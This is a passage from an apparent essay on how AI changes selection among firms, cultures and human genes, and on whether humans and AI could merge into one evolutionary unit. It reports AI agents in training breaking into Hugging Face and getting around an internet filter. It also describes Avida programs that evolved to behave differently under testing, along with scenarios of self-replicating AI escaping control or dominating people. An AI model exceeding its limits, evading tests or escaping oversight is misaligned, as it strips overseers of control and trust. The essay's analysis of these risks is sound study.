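To show that AI is changing firms through selection, researchers would have to find that firms using it grow faster or close less often than similar firms that don't, and that AI is the reason. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about adoption. The share of American firms using AI was 18% and, eight months later, 22%, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

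Selection can hardly explain a rise this fast. If no firms had switched, the number of firms using AI would have had to grow nearly 30% more than the number of other firms in those eight months. Some new firms no doubt use AI from the start, but most of the increase must come from existing firms that started using it. At that rate, about 7% of the remaining firms would adopt AI each year, a little faster than the imitation in the growth example.

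Firms adopting AI don't seem to be copying proven success. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Managers may be investing in the hope of later profits, or following one another. Alchian's warning about questionnaires applies here, since a survey of managers reaches only firms that still exist and doesn't show whether those that closed had used AI more or less.

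Productivity gains from AI can also shrink before they affect a firm's growth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (summarised in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Developers can therefore write far more code without producing more software that people use, which is what the market rewards. These findings don't rule out strong selection in future, especially as AI agents become more capable. So far they support imitation and decision as the main ways AI is spreading among firms.

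### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

AI companies face more competitive pressure to use and develop AI than any other institutions. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in a new version of its safety policy, effective from 24 February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

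Hendrycks would have predicted this, as would Kulveit and colleagues, since a company founded with safety as a central aim had made its caution depend on its rivals. But no careful laboratory had gone bankrupt and left the field to careless ones. Anthropic made a decision, acting on what it expected competition to do. One case also can't show how much competition mattered compared with other reasons, because a company that wanted to continue anyway would also have reason to mention its competitors.

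Six months later, the laboratories did stop some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that by the end of the month OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay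 within its limits in internal tests.

These pauses refute the strongest version of the competitive argument, that competition prevents any laboratory from stopping. They are weaker evidence against a moderate version. The companies acted after embarrassing incidents, when carrying on could have driven away customers or brought regulation, so caution may have been in their commercial interest. A short pause also sacrifices little growth. A company that doubles in size every year but stops growing for two weeks ends the year less than 3% smaller than it would have been. If it stops growing for six months, it ends up 29% smaller, and a rival that kept going may have taken its customers.

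A longer pause would therefore be much easier if rivals paused too. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of development. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's broadest pause.

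## How AI changes selection on human culture and genes

Cultural evolution is change in the frequency of ideas, practices and institutions as people copy them, alter them and keep some longer than others. A firm that copies its rival's way of using AI takes part in this process, which also affects the words people use, the stories they write and the way they play board games. In the cultural form of the pressure claim, AI changes which ideas, practices and institutions spread. The genetic form is that AI changes who has children, and therefore which genes become more common.

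### Where AI enters cultural evolution

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of the claim that AI changes how culture evolves. They define culture as information that people get from one another and that can affect their behavior. Culture in this sense meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution (variation, transmission and selection), and they argue that AI affects each of them. An image generator that draws an avocado-shaped armchair produces a new variant. A chatbot that explains an old proof to a student transmits an existing one. A program that ranks posts in a social media feed affects selection by filtering which ones people see.

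AI causes selection most directly by filtering what people see. Suppose readers are equally likely to share an angry post and a calm one, but the ranking program shows the angry post to twice as many people. The angry post is then copied twice as often, although readers don't prefer it. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that the "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, gave the largest boost to accounts that were already the most popular. Filtering also affects which variants people create, because they learn what the program promotes and make more of it.

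*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, adds that AI can replace the people with whom someone talks things over. It presents this as the most profound of AI's cultural effects, because people develop their values partly by arguing with friends and mentors. Its claim that AI conversation partners would cut culture off from human experience holds only if they replace nearly all the human ones. Someone who discusses a divorce with a chatbot still draws on their experience of the marriage, and probably talks to friends or family about it as well.

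Selection is only one possible reason people start to behave more like AI systems. They may be seeing more AI output (exposure) or producing the same words or moves themselves (copying). Selection occurs when some variants spread more than their alternatives because of their characteristics. A study can show exposure, copying or selection without showing the other two.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that people have played for thousands of years. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games and became superhuman by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. These programs clearly produced variants of play that people had not.

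In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 to find out whether the players had changed in response to superhuman AI. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play barely improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

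Players also became more original. The researchers identified the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their records. After 2016 this move tended to come sooner, even though the growing stock of recorded games made originality harder. These novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves before superhuman AI, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game.

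The professionals' improvement went beyond memorising the programs' moves. The quality of their moves rose even among the 60% that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games differ from every earlier game, so a player can't have memorised the best reply. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.

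*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) shows that the AI's standard for judging human moves captures something that helps people beat other people, so the measure does not just reward playing like a program. Across nearly a million moves in matches between humans, the winners' moves fell short of the standard by an average of 3.43 points and the losers' by 3.88. The difference per move is slight. A randomly chosen winner's move comes closer to the standard than a randomly chosen loser's move only about 53% of the time. But each player makes dozens of moves in a game, so small advantages add up.

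Whether the improvement counts as selection depends on whether the evolving population is players or moves. Selection among players explains little, because Shin and colleagues controlled for differences between players, so their result doesn't come from stronger players replacing weak ones who retire. The players themselves changed, which belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection among moves is very likely, because professionals have every reason to keep the moves that win and drop the ones that lose. But the study didn't trace moves from one player to the next, so it can't distinguish this from players working out good moves on their own with a program's help. It also had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. The evidence that AI caused the improvement is mostly its timing, which is hard to dismiss after 66 flat years.

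### A strategy that outlived its inventors

A laboratory experiment can record who learns from whom. For *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people for 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Each player made ten moves through a network whose links added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650.

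In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. The programs had trained on 1,000 networks in the time a person took to practise on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some of the five might be programs, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher, although machines made up 37.5% of the possible teachers. This is selection in the full sense, because the learners could see the teachers' scores and the strategy caused those scores. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers in the mixed populations led back to a machine.

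Even so, the strategy lasted through every generation in only nine of the 15 mixed populations. In the other six, the machines still had cultural descendants, but those descendants had lost the strategy that made the machines successful, because learning did not pass it on reliably enough.

Brinkmann and colleagues also ran simulations, in which adding machines helped the population discover and keep a difficult strategy if learners picked the highest scorer as their teacher, but not if they picked a teacher at random. Copying alone may not make a solution last. In an earlier study, from 2022, people imitated an AI system's better solutions, but later learners did not take them up, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

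The scores make the 2025 result hard to apply to ordinary life. Someone choosing between two pieces of marriage advice never sees how people who followed each one fared on average. If people can't see which variant works, they may keep the one that sounds confident or comes from a familiar source, and selection will favour those features.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Language leaves enormous written records, though it offers no score of this kind. These records are hard to interpret because a chatbot may have produced the text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined over 15 million abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. A fashionable word in such an abstract may have come directly from the model.

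Yakura and colleagues studied speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, which first appeared in 2024. They began with about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions, and later expanded the study to 360,445 talks and 771,591 podcast episodes. They looked for words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift". Use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The podcasts matter because some speakers may have been reading scripts drafted by a chatbot, whereas speakers in unscripted conversation must have picked up the words themselves.

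That is evidence of copying, but copying can make a word more common without selection. Suppose a fifth of the English that people take in comes from chatbots, which use "delve" ten times as often as people do. People who repeat words as often as they encounter them will then use "delve" 2.8 times as often as before (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), without preferring it to "examine". The biological equivalent is migration, in which a population changes because individuals arrive from elsewhere, whether or not they are better at reproducing.

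If people select among the words chatbots supply, some words should spread more than others that chatbots supply equally often. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports something close to this in scientific abstracts. "Delve" became less frequent soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024 as a sign of ChatGPT, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but people don't notice, kept spreading. Writers seem to have been removing words that would suggest they had used ChatGPT. Newer models may also have used "delve" less, which would produce the same decline without any choice by writers. If writers' choices do explain the decline, selection is making AI's influence on language harder to see without weakening it.

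*Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats chatbots as a new contributor to language change, an old process that nobody plans. People and institutions still select which contributions become normal, as when a journal editor deletes "delve" or a teacher accepts it.

### Whether writing becomes more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could request one story idea from a language model, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by about 8%, and less creative writers benefited most. But the stories by writers with access to AI ideas resembled one another more than the stories by writers who had no help.

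Access to the ideas was assigned at random, so the experiment is good evidence that AI caused the similarity. It covers only one step of copying, from the program to the writer. Nobody went on to imitate the stories, so the experiment can't show which ones would have spread.

In another experiment, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without an AI system that suggested text (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2025). The suggestions made the two groups' writing more similar by moving the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

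A slight push of this kind could have large effects if repeated. Suppose a chatbot revises texts that people keep reworking, and each time replaces 10% of the remaining local expressions with standard ones. After ten revisions, 65% are gone. No text left more copies than any other, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole change. Researchers who study culture call the end point of such a process an attractor. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which a weak bias shared by individuals led large groups to invent similar categories for unfamiliar things. Chatbots that share a weak bias might steer their users in the same way.

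Less variety would also give selection less to act on. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that language models will preserve today's norms and biases, because they learn from present culture, reproduce it worldwide, and so influence the text that later models learn from. This would slow cultural evolution, whereas AI sped it up in Go.

The explanation may lie in how the two kinds of AI learn. AlphaGo Zero was trained to find winning moves, and nothing in its training kept it close to human habits. The first chatbots learned mainly by predicting human text, which favours the typical answer. Developers also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the contrast is now less sharp. Still, the contrast suggests that AI will add variety in fields such as mathematics, where a program can test its own attempts, and reduce variety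 in writing such as condolence letters, where a program can only draw on what people usually write.

### Brooks on human genes

AI affects human genes only if it changes which people have more children and those people differ genetically from the rest. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks considered how this might happen in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, published in The Quarterly Review of Biology in 2024. He looked at everyday uses such as dating apps and virtual friends, and left out extinction and cyborgs.

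His analogy is the early domestication of dogs. In an article that Worldcrunch republished, he describes how grey wolves began to hang around human camps about 30,000 years ago. People chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves, so genes for aggression became rarer, though no one intended to breed a dog. AI could also select among people without anyone intending it.

Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways* lists several predictions that Brooks presents as speculative, including smaller brains and selection on attention span, personality and susceptibility to mood disorders. Brooks argues that writing and shared knowledge have already reduced how much each person has to remember, and that AI will reduce it further. Smaller heads make birth safer, so they could spread once large brains matter less. Brooks assumes that human brains have shrunk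 over recent millennia, but anthropologists dispute how much they shrank and when.

In the argument about attention, AI and humans are like two species that live together. Such species may start out helping each other, but one can gradually come to exploit the other. Brooks thinks this may have happened with social media platforms, since they began as a convenient way to keep in touch and now deprive many users of sleep and company. If such products affect who finds a partner or stays healthy, people who can ignore them may leave more descendants.

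Partner choice is the most direct way for AI to change selection. Brooks thinks that AI friends and lovers are probably already affecting people's success in finding mates. A lonely man who spends his evenings with an AI companion may stop looking for a partner, or he may gain the confidence to approach one, with opposite effects on how many children he has. *Artificial companions shape embodied desire and human attraction* suggests that long-term use may change what people expect from a relationship and how well they tolerate a partner's independence. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs empirical testing.

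A change in family size causes selection only if it is larger for people with some heritable trait, such as shyness. If AI companions reduced everyone's number of children by 20%, the population would shrink, but no gene would become more common as a result.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders have a simple formula for predicting how far such selection will move a trait in one generation:

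$$R=h^2S.$$

The response, $R$, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential, $S$, is the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of everyone in their generation. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that children reliably inherit.

Suppose AI makes life harder for people who are easily distracted, so that parents have an average attention span 0.1 standard deviations above that of their generation. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a trait is. For adult height within one sex it is about 7 cm.) If the heritability is 0.3, the response is

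$$0.3\times0.1=0.03$$

standard deviations per generation. On the scale of height, that would be about 2 mm. In terms of the Price equation, the selection term is +0.1 and the transmission term is −0.07, because most of the parents' advantage came from causes that their children don't inherit.

At this rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take about 33 generations, or 1,000 years. A selection differential of 0.1 is already quite strong. It would be only about half as large if a tenth of the population took up AI companions, had half as many children as everyone else, and were on average one standard deviation less sociable than the whole population. The rest would then average 0.11 standard deviations above the mean, and the average parent, counted once per child, would be 0.053 above it. With the same heritability, sociability would rise by 0.016 standard deviations per generation.

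*Pan-Evo*, an article on the evolution of information, argues that selection for smaller brains could be even slower, taking thousands of generations, because the genetic variants involved are usually rare and recessive, meaning they take effect only in people who inherit two copies. The arithmetic is right for a single gene of this kind. If a variant has a frequency of 1% and people with two copies have 1% more children, it needs about 5,000 generations to reach 2%. But normal differences in brain size come mostly from a great many common variants with tiny effects. The breeder's equation describes such traits better, and it allows a noticeable change in centuries.

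All these figures assume that the pressure stays the same. A trait that helps people cope with the AI products of 2026 may be useless with those of 2056, so 33 generations of steady selection for it seems very unlikely. Past cultural changes have altered human genes, but those changes lasted much longer. Europeans kept dairy animals for thousands of years before the ability to digest milk in adulthood became common.

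Culture can respond far sooner than genes because people can adopt a habit from anyone, at any age, and pass it on the same day. Genes pass only from parents to children, about once every 30 years. If 10% of the people who lack some AI-related habit take it up each year, 96% of the population will have it after 30 years. Over the same period, the selection on attention span in the example would raise the share of people above the old top 2.5% mark to about 2.7%. Professional Go changed visibly within five years, and words typical of chatbots entered speech even faster. According to Neuroscience News, Brooks also expects the genetic effects to be small compared with the effects on people's lives and on culture.

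### Comparison with printing, contraception and recommendation algorithms

Högberg (2026) argues in *Becoming human in the age of AI* that human minds have developed together with technology since the oldest known stone tools were made, about 3.3 million years ago. AI would therefore not be the first technology to change selection on culture or genes, and it is new only if it does something that earlier technologies did not.

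| Technology | Produces variants | Passes them on | Filters what people see | Affects who has children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Rarely, through errors | Yes, in identical copies | Only through publishers' choices | Indirectly |
| Contraception | No | No | No | Directly |
| Recommendation algorithms | No | Yes, by linking people to each other and to content | Yes, for each user | Possibly, through dating apps |
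| Generative AI | Yes | Yes, in conversation | Yes, by choosing what to include in an answer | Possibly, through companions |

Printing made copies cheap and accurate, which *Machine culture* treats as a change in transmission. It contrasts this with the arrival of gunpowder from China, which added a variant, and the revival of classical ideals, which changed what Europeans selected. AI affects variation, transmission and selection at the same time. Newspapers did too, but reporters wrote the articles and editors chose which to print. A chatbot can write, select and deliver text without a person deciding each case, and it can give every reader a different version.

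Recommendation algorithms are a closer precedent, because they already choose for each user without a human editor. They are also AI systems by most definitions, so part of what people call AI's effect on culture is about as old as the search engine. *The dynamics of cultural systems* contrasts both recommenders and generative AI with the pocket calculator, an earlier device that took over mental work. Users can check a calculator's answer by hand, but they have no way to check which posts a feed left out. Generative AI can also write a new post when no existing one would hold the user's attention.

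Machines were producing useful cultural variants before the current wave of AI. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a program developed at IBM, taught itself backgammon, and leading players changed some of their opening moves after studying it. Since then, machine-generated variants have expanded from a few board games to nearly everything people write, and their audience has grown from a few experts to hundreds of millions of users.

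Researchers disagree about how much weight to give AI's influence on cultural evolution. *Technohybridism* cites a 2025 article by Farrell and colleagues that compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Guilbeault and colleagues claim that AI introduces evolutionary dynamics "unprecedented in human cultural history", because the models researchers use to measure a culture are now also part of it. For example, a language model's forecast of next year's slang may be wrong because people will have spent the year talking to language models. James Evans co-wrote both the Farrell article and the Guilbeault paper, and the two views are compatible, since AI may belong in the same category as print and markets and still behave differently from either.

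The case that AI is new is much weaker for genes than for culture. Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the 1960s, and now they have fewer than two and a half. Contraception, schooling and better child survival all contributed to this fall, and contraception made the number of children people have depend far more on how many they want. Any heritable trait that affects how much people want children therefore came under stronger selection, decades before anyone had an AI companion. But an AI companion, unlike contraception, offers a substitute for a partner. To find out whether that matters for human evolution, researchers would have to follow users long enough to count their children, and compare the numbers with those for similar people who never used a companion.

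## Whether humans and AI could become one unit of selection

An AI companion that changes how many children its user has is still part of the user's environment, as a cold winter would be. Under the merger claim, the person and the AI would reproduce together, and selection would act on the pair. Such a merger has happened before in human ancestry, when two single-celled organisms combined to form the ancestor of every cell in the human body.

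Roughly two billion years ago, two microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon, began living closely together. The archaeon probably belonged to a group called the Asgards, according to UT Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life*. At first each could reproduce without the other. Eventually the bacterium lived inside the archaeon and the two reproduced as a unit, so neither could leave descendants alone. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release most of the energy that human cells use. They keep only 37 genes of their own and can't survive outside the cell.

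The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey explains the genetic evidence for this merger in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research* (Rainey (2023)). Genes in the cell's nucleus resemble those of living archaea, and mitochondrial genes resemble those of living bacteria. It is less settled whether the merger was a single event with only two partners. One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* welcomed the study for challenging that picture. Even if more microbes contributed, organisms that once reproduced independently became parts of a cell that reproduces as a whole.

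### Two definitions of a major transition

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes eight events that changed how evolution works, including the origin of the complex cell. Several of these events joined separate reproducers into a new individual. Others changed how living things store hereditary information or pass it on. The genetic code and human language, the last event on the list, did this without merging separate reproducers.

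Critics objected that these events have too little in common to form one category. Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson called their 2011 chapter on the subject *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution*. The biologist Matthew Herron agreed that the list lacked unity and proposed keeping only the events that produced new individuals. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares Herron's transitions with other scientists' lists of crucial steps towards humanity. Herron's narrower list includes the origins of life, complex cells and animals, but not the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

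A language model stores part of a culture's knowledge in a new form, and people learn from it, so AI could count as a major transition in information even if it never merged with humans. It is unclear how large a change must be to count, since writing and printing also changed how people pass on what they know. But AI would not be a transition in individuality unless combinations of people and AI met Lewontin's conditions as units, as the merger claim requires.

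### Rainey's inherited device

Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that humans and AI could become one unit of selection soon and with little new technology. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Their AI devices vary too, because each one adapts to its user, but devices don't have offspring. Rainey's solution is a rule requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The hardware can change completely, as long as the child receives what the software has learned about living with that family.

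The rule solves the problem of how pairs first come to reproduce. Selection among pairs can't explain this, because it can't begin until they reproduce. Rainey proposes that something outside the pair, which he calls a scaffold, can impose reproduction on it. His example from nature is a pond in which microbes form mats around scattered reeds. When one mat dies, cells from another colonise the vacant reed and found a new mat that resembles the old one. The mats reproduce only because the reeds are spaced apart, but longer-lived mats still leave more offspring. For people and AI, the scaffold would be a law or a strong custom.

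Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one that glowed red and one that glowed green. His colleagues put mixtures of both into 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 wells whose colour was closest to an even mixture and used each to start two new wells. After 35 rounds, these communities still contained both strains. In a comparison group, where the researchers picked the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well. Selection among communities had therefore overcome selection among cells.

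The experimenters did all the work of reproduction, so the red and green bacteria had not become one organism. Rainey expects that under continued selection the partners would evolve ways of staying together, and mathematical models by his group show how this could make the scaffold unnecessary. He predicts the same for people and AI, with growing dependence eventually replacing the law.

Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria ten weeks, but 35 human generations would take about a thousand years. Rainey calls the transition "imminently realizable", which is fair if he means that a government could impose the rule, but the rule would have to last until genetic dependence had evolved. Learned dependence could develop much sooner, but people could reverse it by teaching the next generation differently.

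### From interdependence to inheritance

Two years later, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing interdependence could lead humans and AI to function as an integrated individual, with selection acting on the whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI influences who finds a partner or a job, people and AI systems shape each other through constant feedback, and people increasingly rely on AI to remember things and make decisions. In the merged individual, humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

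These signs show interdependence, which is common and rarely leads to a merger. People in cities would starve without wheat, and cultivated wheat would do badly without farmers, but wheat and people still reproduce separately. For humans and AI to merge, a person's reproduction would have to become linked to the copying of that person's AI.

It is also unclear which humans the new individual would include. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the blogger Deric Bownds reads the essay as describing competition between whole cultures combined with their AI systems. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduces the journal issue containing Rainey's 2023 paper, describes a model in which a closed human group and its culture became a unit at least half a million years ago, without AI. Rainey rejected whole societies as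 candidates in that paper. One society can expand and displace another, as grey squirrels displaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies don't produce offspring societies the way a beehive produces new hives. Adding AI to a culture would not by itself enable it to produce offspring.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, addresses a further difference from the complex cell. The bacterium came from outside its partner's lineage, whereas people made AI. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage produces a new component and that component then becomes part of what its offspring inherit. He distinguishes three ways in which AI might be involved:

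| Kind of AI | How it is connected to human reproduction | Could the combination evolve as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared systems that companies keep retraining, such as today's chatbots | They affect which people have children | Mostly no, because the combination has no offspring |
| AI lineages that reproduce by themselves | They form lasting partnerships with people, as the bacterium did with the archaeon | Yes, if each partner's success comes to depend on the other's |
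| AI that children receive from their parents | It becomes part of each child's development | Yes; Rainey considers this the clearest candidate |

The signs that Rainey and Hochberg listed mostly concern shared systems. Rainey later argued that such systems can act as a scaffold but remain largely outside evolutionary individuality. A borderline case would arise if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. The 2026 paper is also more cautious than its 2023 predecessor. It sets out the conditions for a merger without predicting one, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out.

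### Testing the inherited assistant

Suppose every ten-year-old receives a copy of their mother's AI assistant, including everything it has learned about helping the family. The child uses the copy for life, and daughters pass copies on to their own children. Whether the person and the assistant would then evolve as a pair depends on the details.

The pairs must vary in a way that affects how many children people have, and the variation that matters most is in how person and assistant fit together. In this invented example, some assistants urge their users to go out and others leave them alone:

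| | Assistant urges user to go out | Assistant leaves user alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shy person | 2.2 children | 1.8 children |
| Outgoing person | 1.8 children | 2.2 children |

If all four combinations are equally common, shy and outgoing people both average 2.0 children, and so do the users of both kinds of assistant. Someone who studied people and assistants separately would find no selection on either, although some pairs leave 22% more children than others. This is why Rainey requires children to inherit the interaction between person and AI. Variation among the assistants could easily disappear, for example if one company supplied every family and an update made all the assistants behave alike. Only the human differences would then be left.

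Heredity is harder to secure, because a family would replace its assistant's underlying model many times in one human generation. If it did so once a year and each replacement preserved 95% of what made its assistant different from other families', only 21% of the difference would remain after 30 years. At 99% the figure is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. Copying the assistant's stored memories exactly would not solve this, because a new model may act differently on the same memories. The breeder's equation implies that weak heredity would slow selection but not stop it. Children also get half their genes from a father whose family had a different assistant, which breaks up successful combinations of genes and assistant. This doesn't rule out a single unit of selection, since mitochondria have the same problem and the cell is still an individual.

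Rainey favours inheriting AI assistants from one parent, by analogy with mitochondria. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, the two sets could compete inside the child, and the set that displaced its rival might supply energy poorly. Two inherited assistants might similarly compete for the child's attention. But when only mothers pass on mitochondria, a mitochondrial mutation that makes men infertile doesn't reduce its own chances of being passed on. Likewise, if children inherited assistants only from their mothers, selection would do little to remove a trait that harmed only sons.

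The last condition is that the pair reproduces together. An assistant could also spread between unrelated people, which mitochondria rarely do. Suppose one version reduces its users' descendants by 10%, but a fifth of its users persuade an unrelated person to switch to it. For each user in one generation, it has 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 users in the next, compared with 1.0 for a rival that does neither. It spreads while the families using it shrink. The pair is therefore a unit of selection only to the extent that people get their assistants from their parents. Present practice is far from this. Rainey notes that parents often hand down phones along with their apps and subscriptions, but children also copy their friends, and companies offer everyone the same few models.

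### Beaver dams, cities and languages

Biologists don't count a beaver's dam as part of the beaver, even though dams affect which beavers survive and beavers have evolved to live in the ponds that dams create. Rainey gave two reasons for this in an October 2025 draft with the same title as his 2026 paper. He said that each dam, termite mound or city must be rebuilt, and that none forms a line of parents and offspring together with its makers. In the published version, he drops the claim about rebuilding and acknowledges that dams can outlast the beavers that made them. He classes dams as environment because they are not part of the system that links parents to offspring.

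The revision is an improvement, because a young beaver can take over its parents' dam, just as a child can grow up in its parents' city. But neither can take a copy along. If a pair of beavers raises eight surviving young, there is still only one dam, and the seven that leave must build their own. A good dam therefore does not multiply with the family that built it. By contrast, a parent with eight children could give each of them a complete copy of the family's AI assistant.

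Cities are a less clear case than dams. Some ancient Greek cities founded colonies that kept the mother city's cults, calendar and dialect, so they had something like offspring. But most cities grow by attracting migrants, and their residents can leave and have children elsewhere. A city can change selection on its residents without becoming part of any of them.

Language is the hardest comparison for Rainey. Nearly every child acquires one from its family, it multiplies with the family without using extra resources, and human life would be impossible without it. If language hasn't created a new individual in all this time, an inherited assistant might not either. Rainey replies in his draft that language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers, but an assistant that is copied only when its user has children would have no separate interests either. A better answer is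 that language varies little between neighbouring families, whereas their assistants could differ a good deal. In his 2023 paper, Rainey used a similar distinction to separate AI from hammers, which also evolve along with their users but can't learn from a particular person and respond.

### Firms that could copy themselves

A merger may be more likely in firms than in families. Rainey observes in the 2026 paper that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, training methods and decision rules were encoded in an AI system, somebody could copy the system, recruit new staff and start another firm much like the original. Competition could then favour the firms that produced the most copies. Franchise chains already do something similar with manuals, and AI could make the copies more exact. Firms would also reproduce in months, rather than over a human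 generation.

But the people in such a firm would differ from mitochondria in how they are replaced. A lineage of cells dies out if it stops making new mitochondria, whereas a firm recruits from outside and loses nothing if its staff have no children, as long as it can hire other people's children. Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. Such a firm would be a new unit of selection that included human work but not human reproduction, so selection on it would protect people less than selection on families does.

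### Merger and replacement

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn of a major transition involving AI, but in theirs AI replaces or dominates humans. People and AI would remain separate populations, with AI controlling its own reproduction. People dominated by AI might resemble cattle. A farmer controls which cattle breed, but the farmer and the herd are not one individual, because they reproduce separately and the farmer can sell the herd.

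Rainey treats self-replicating AI that escapes control as a separate danger from merger. He illustrates it with work by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on Avida, a system of self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so he moved each mutant to a test environment, measured its speed and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that stopped reproducing in the test environment and resumed afterwards. Ofria then varied the test environment at random to make it harder to recognise, and programs evolved that hedged their bets.

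Evidence for one outcome is often evidence against the other. An AI system that could copy itself onto rented computers would have less need of any particular family, so its success would depend less on that family's. This would be a step toward the ecosystem scenario. Rainey gives transmissible cancer as an example of a part that escapes. One such cancer began as a dog's own cells and now spreads from dog to dog as a separate lineage, harming the dogs. But independent reproduction doesn't rule out a later merger, since the ancestor of mitochondria was an independent bacterium. The outcome depends on whether an AI lineage would gain more from its hosts' descendants or from finding new hosts.

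People could also end up as the subordinate partner in a merger with AI. The human line would still continue for as long as the pair needed human bodies to reproduce, whereas replacement would end it.

### What people would lose

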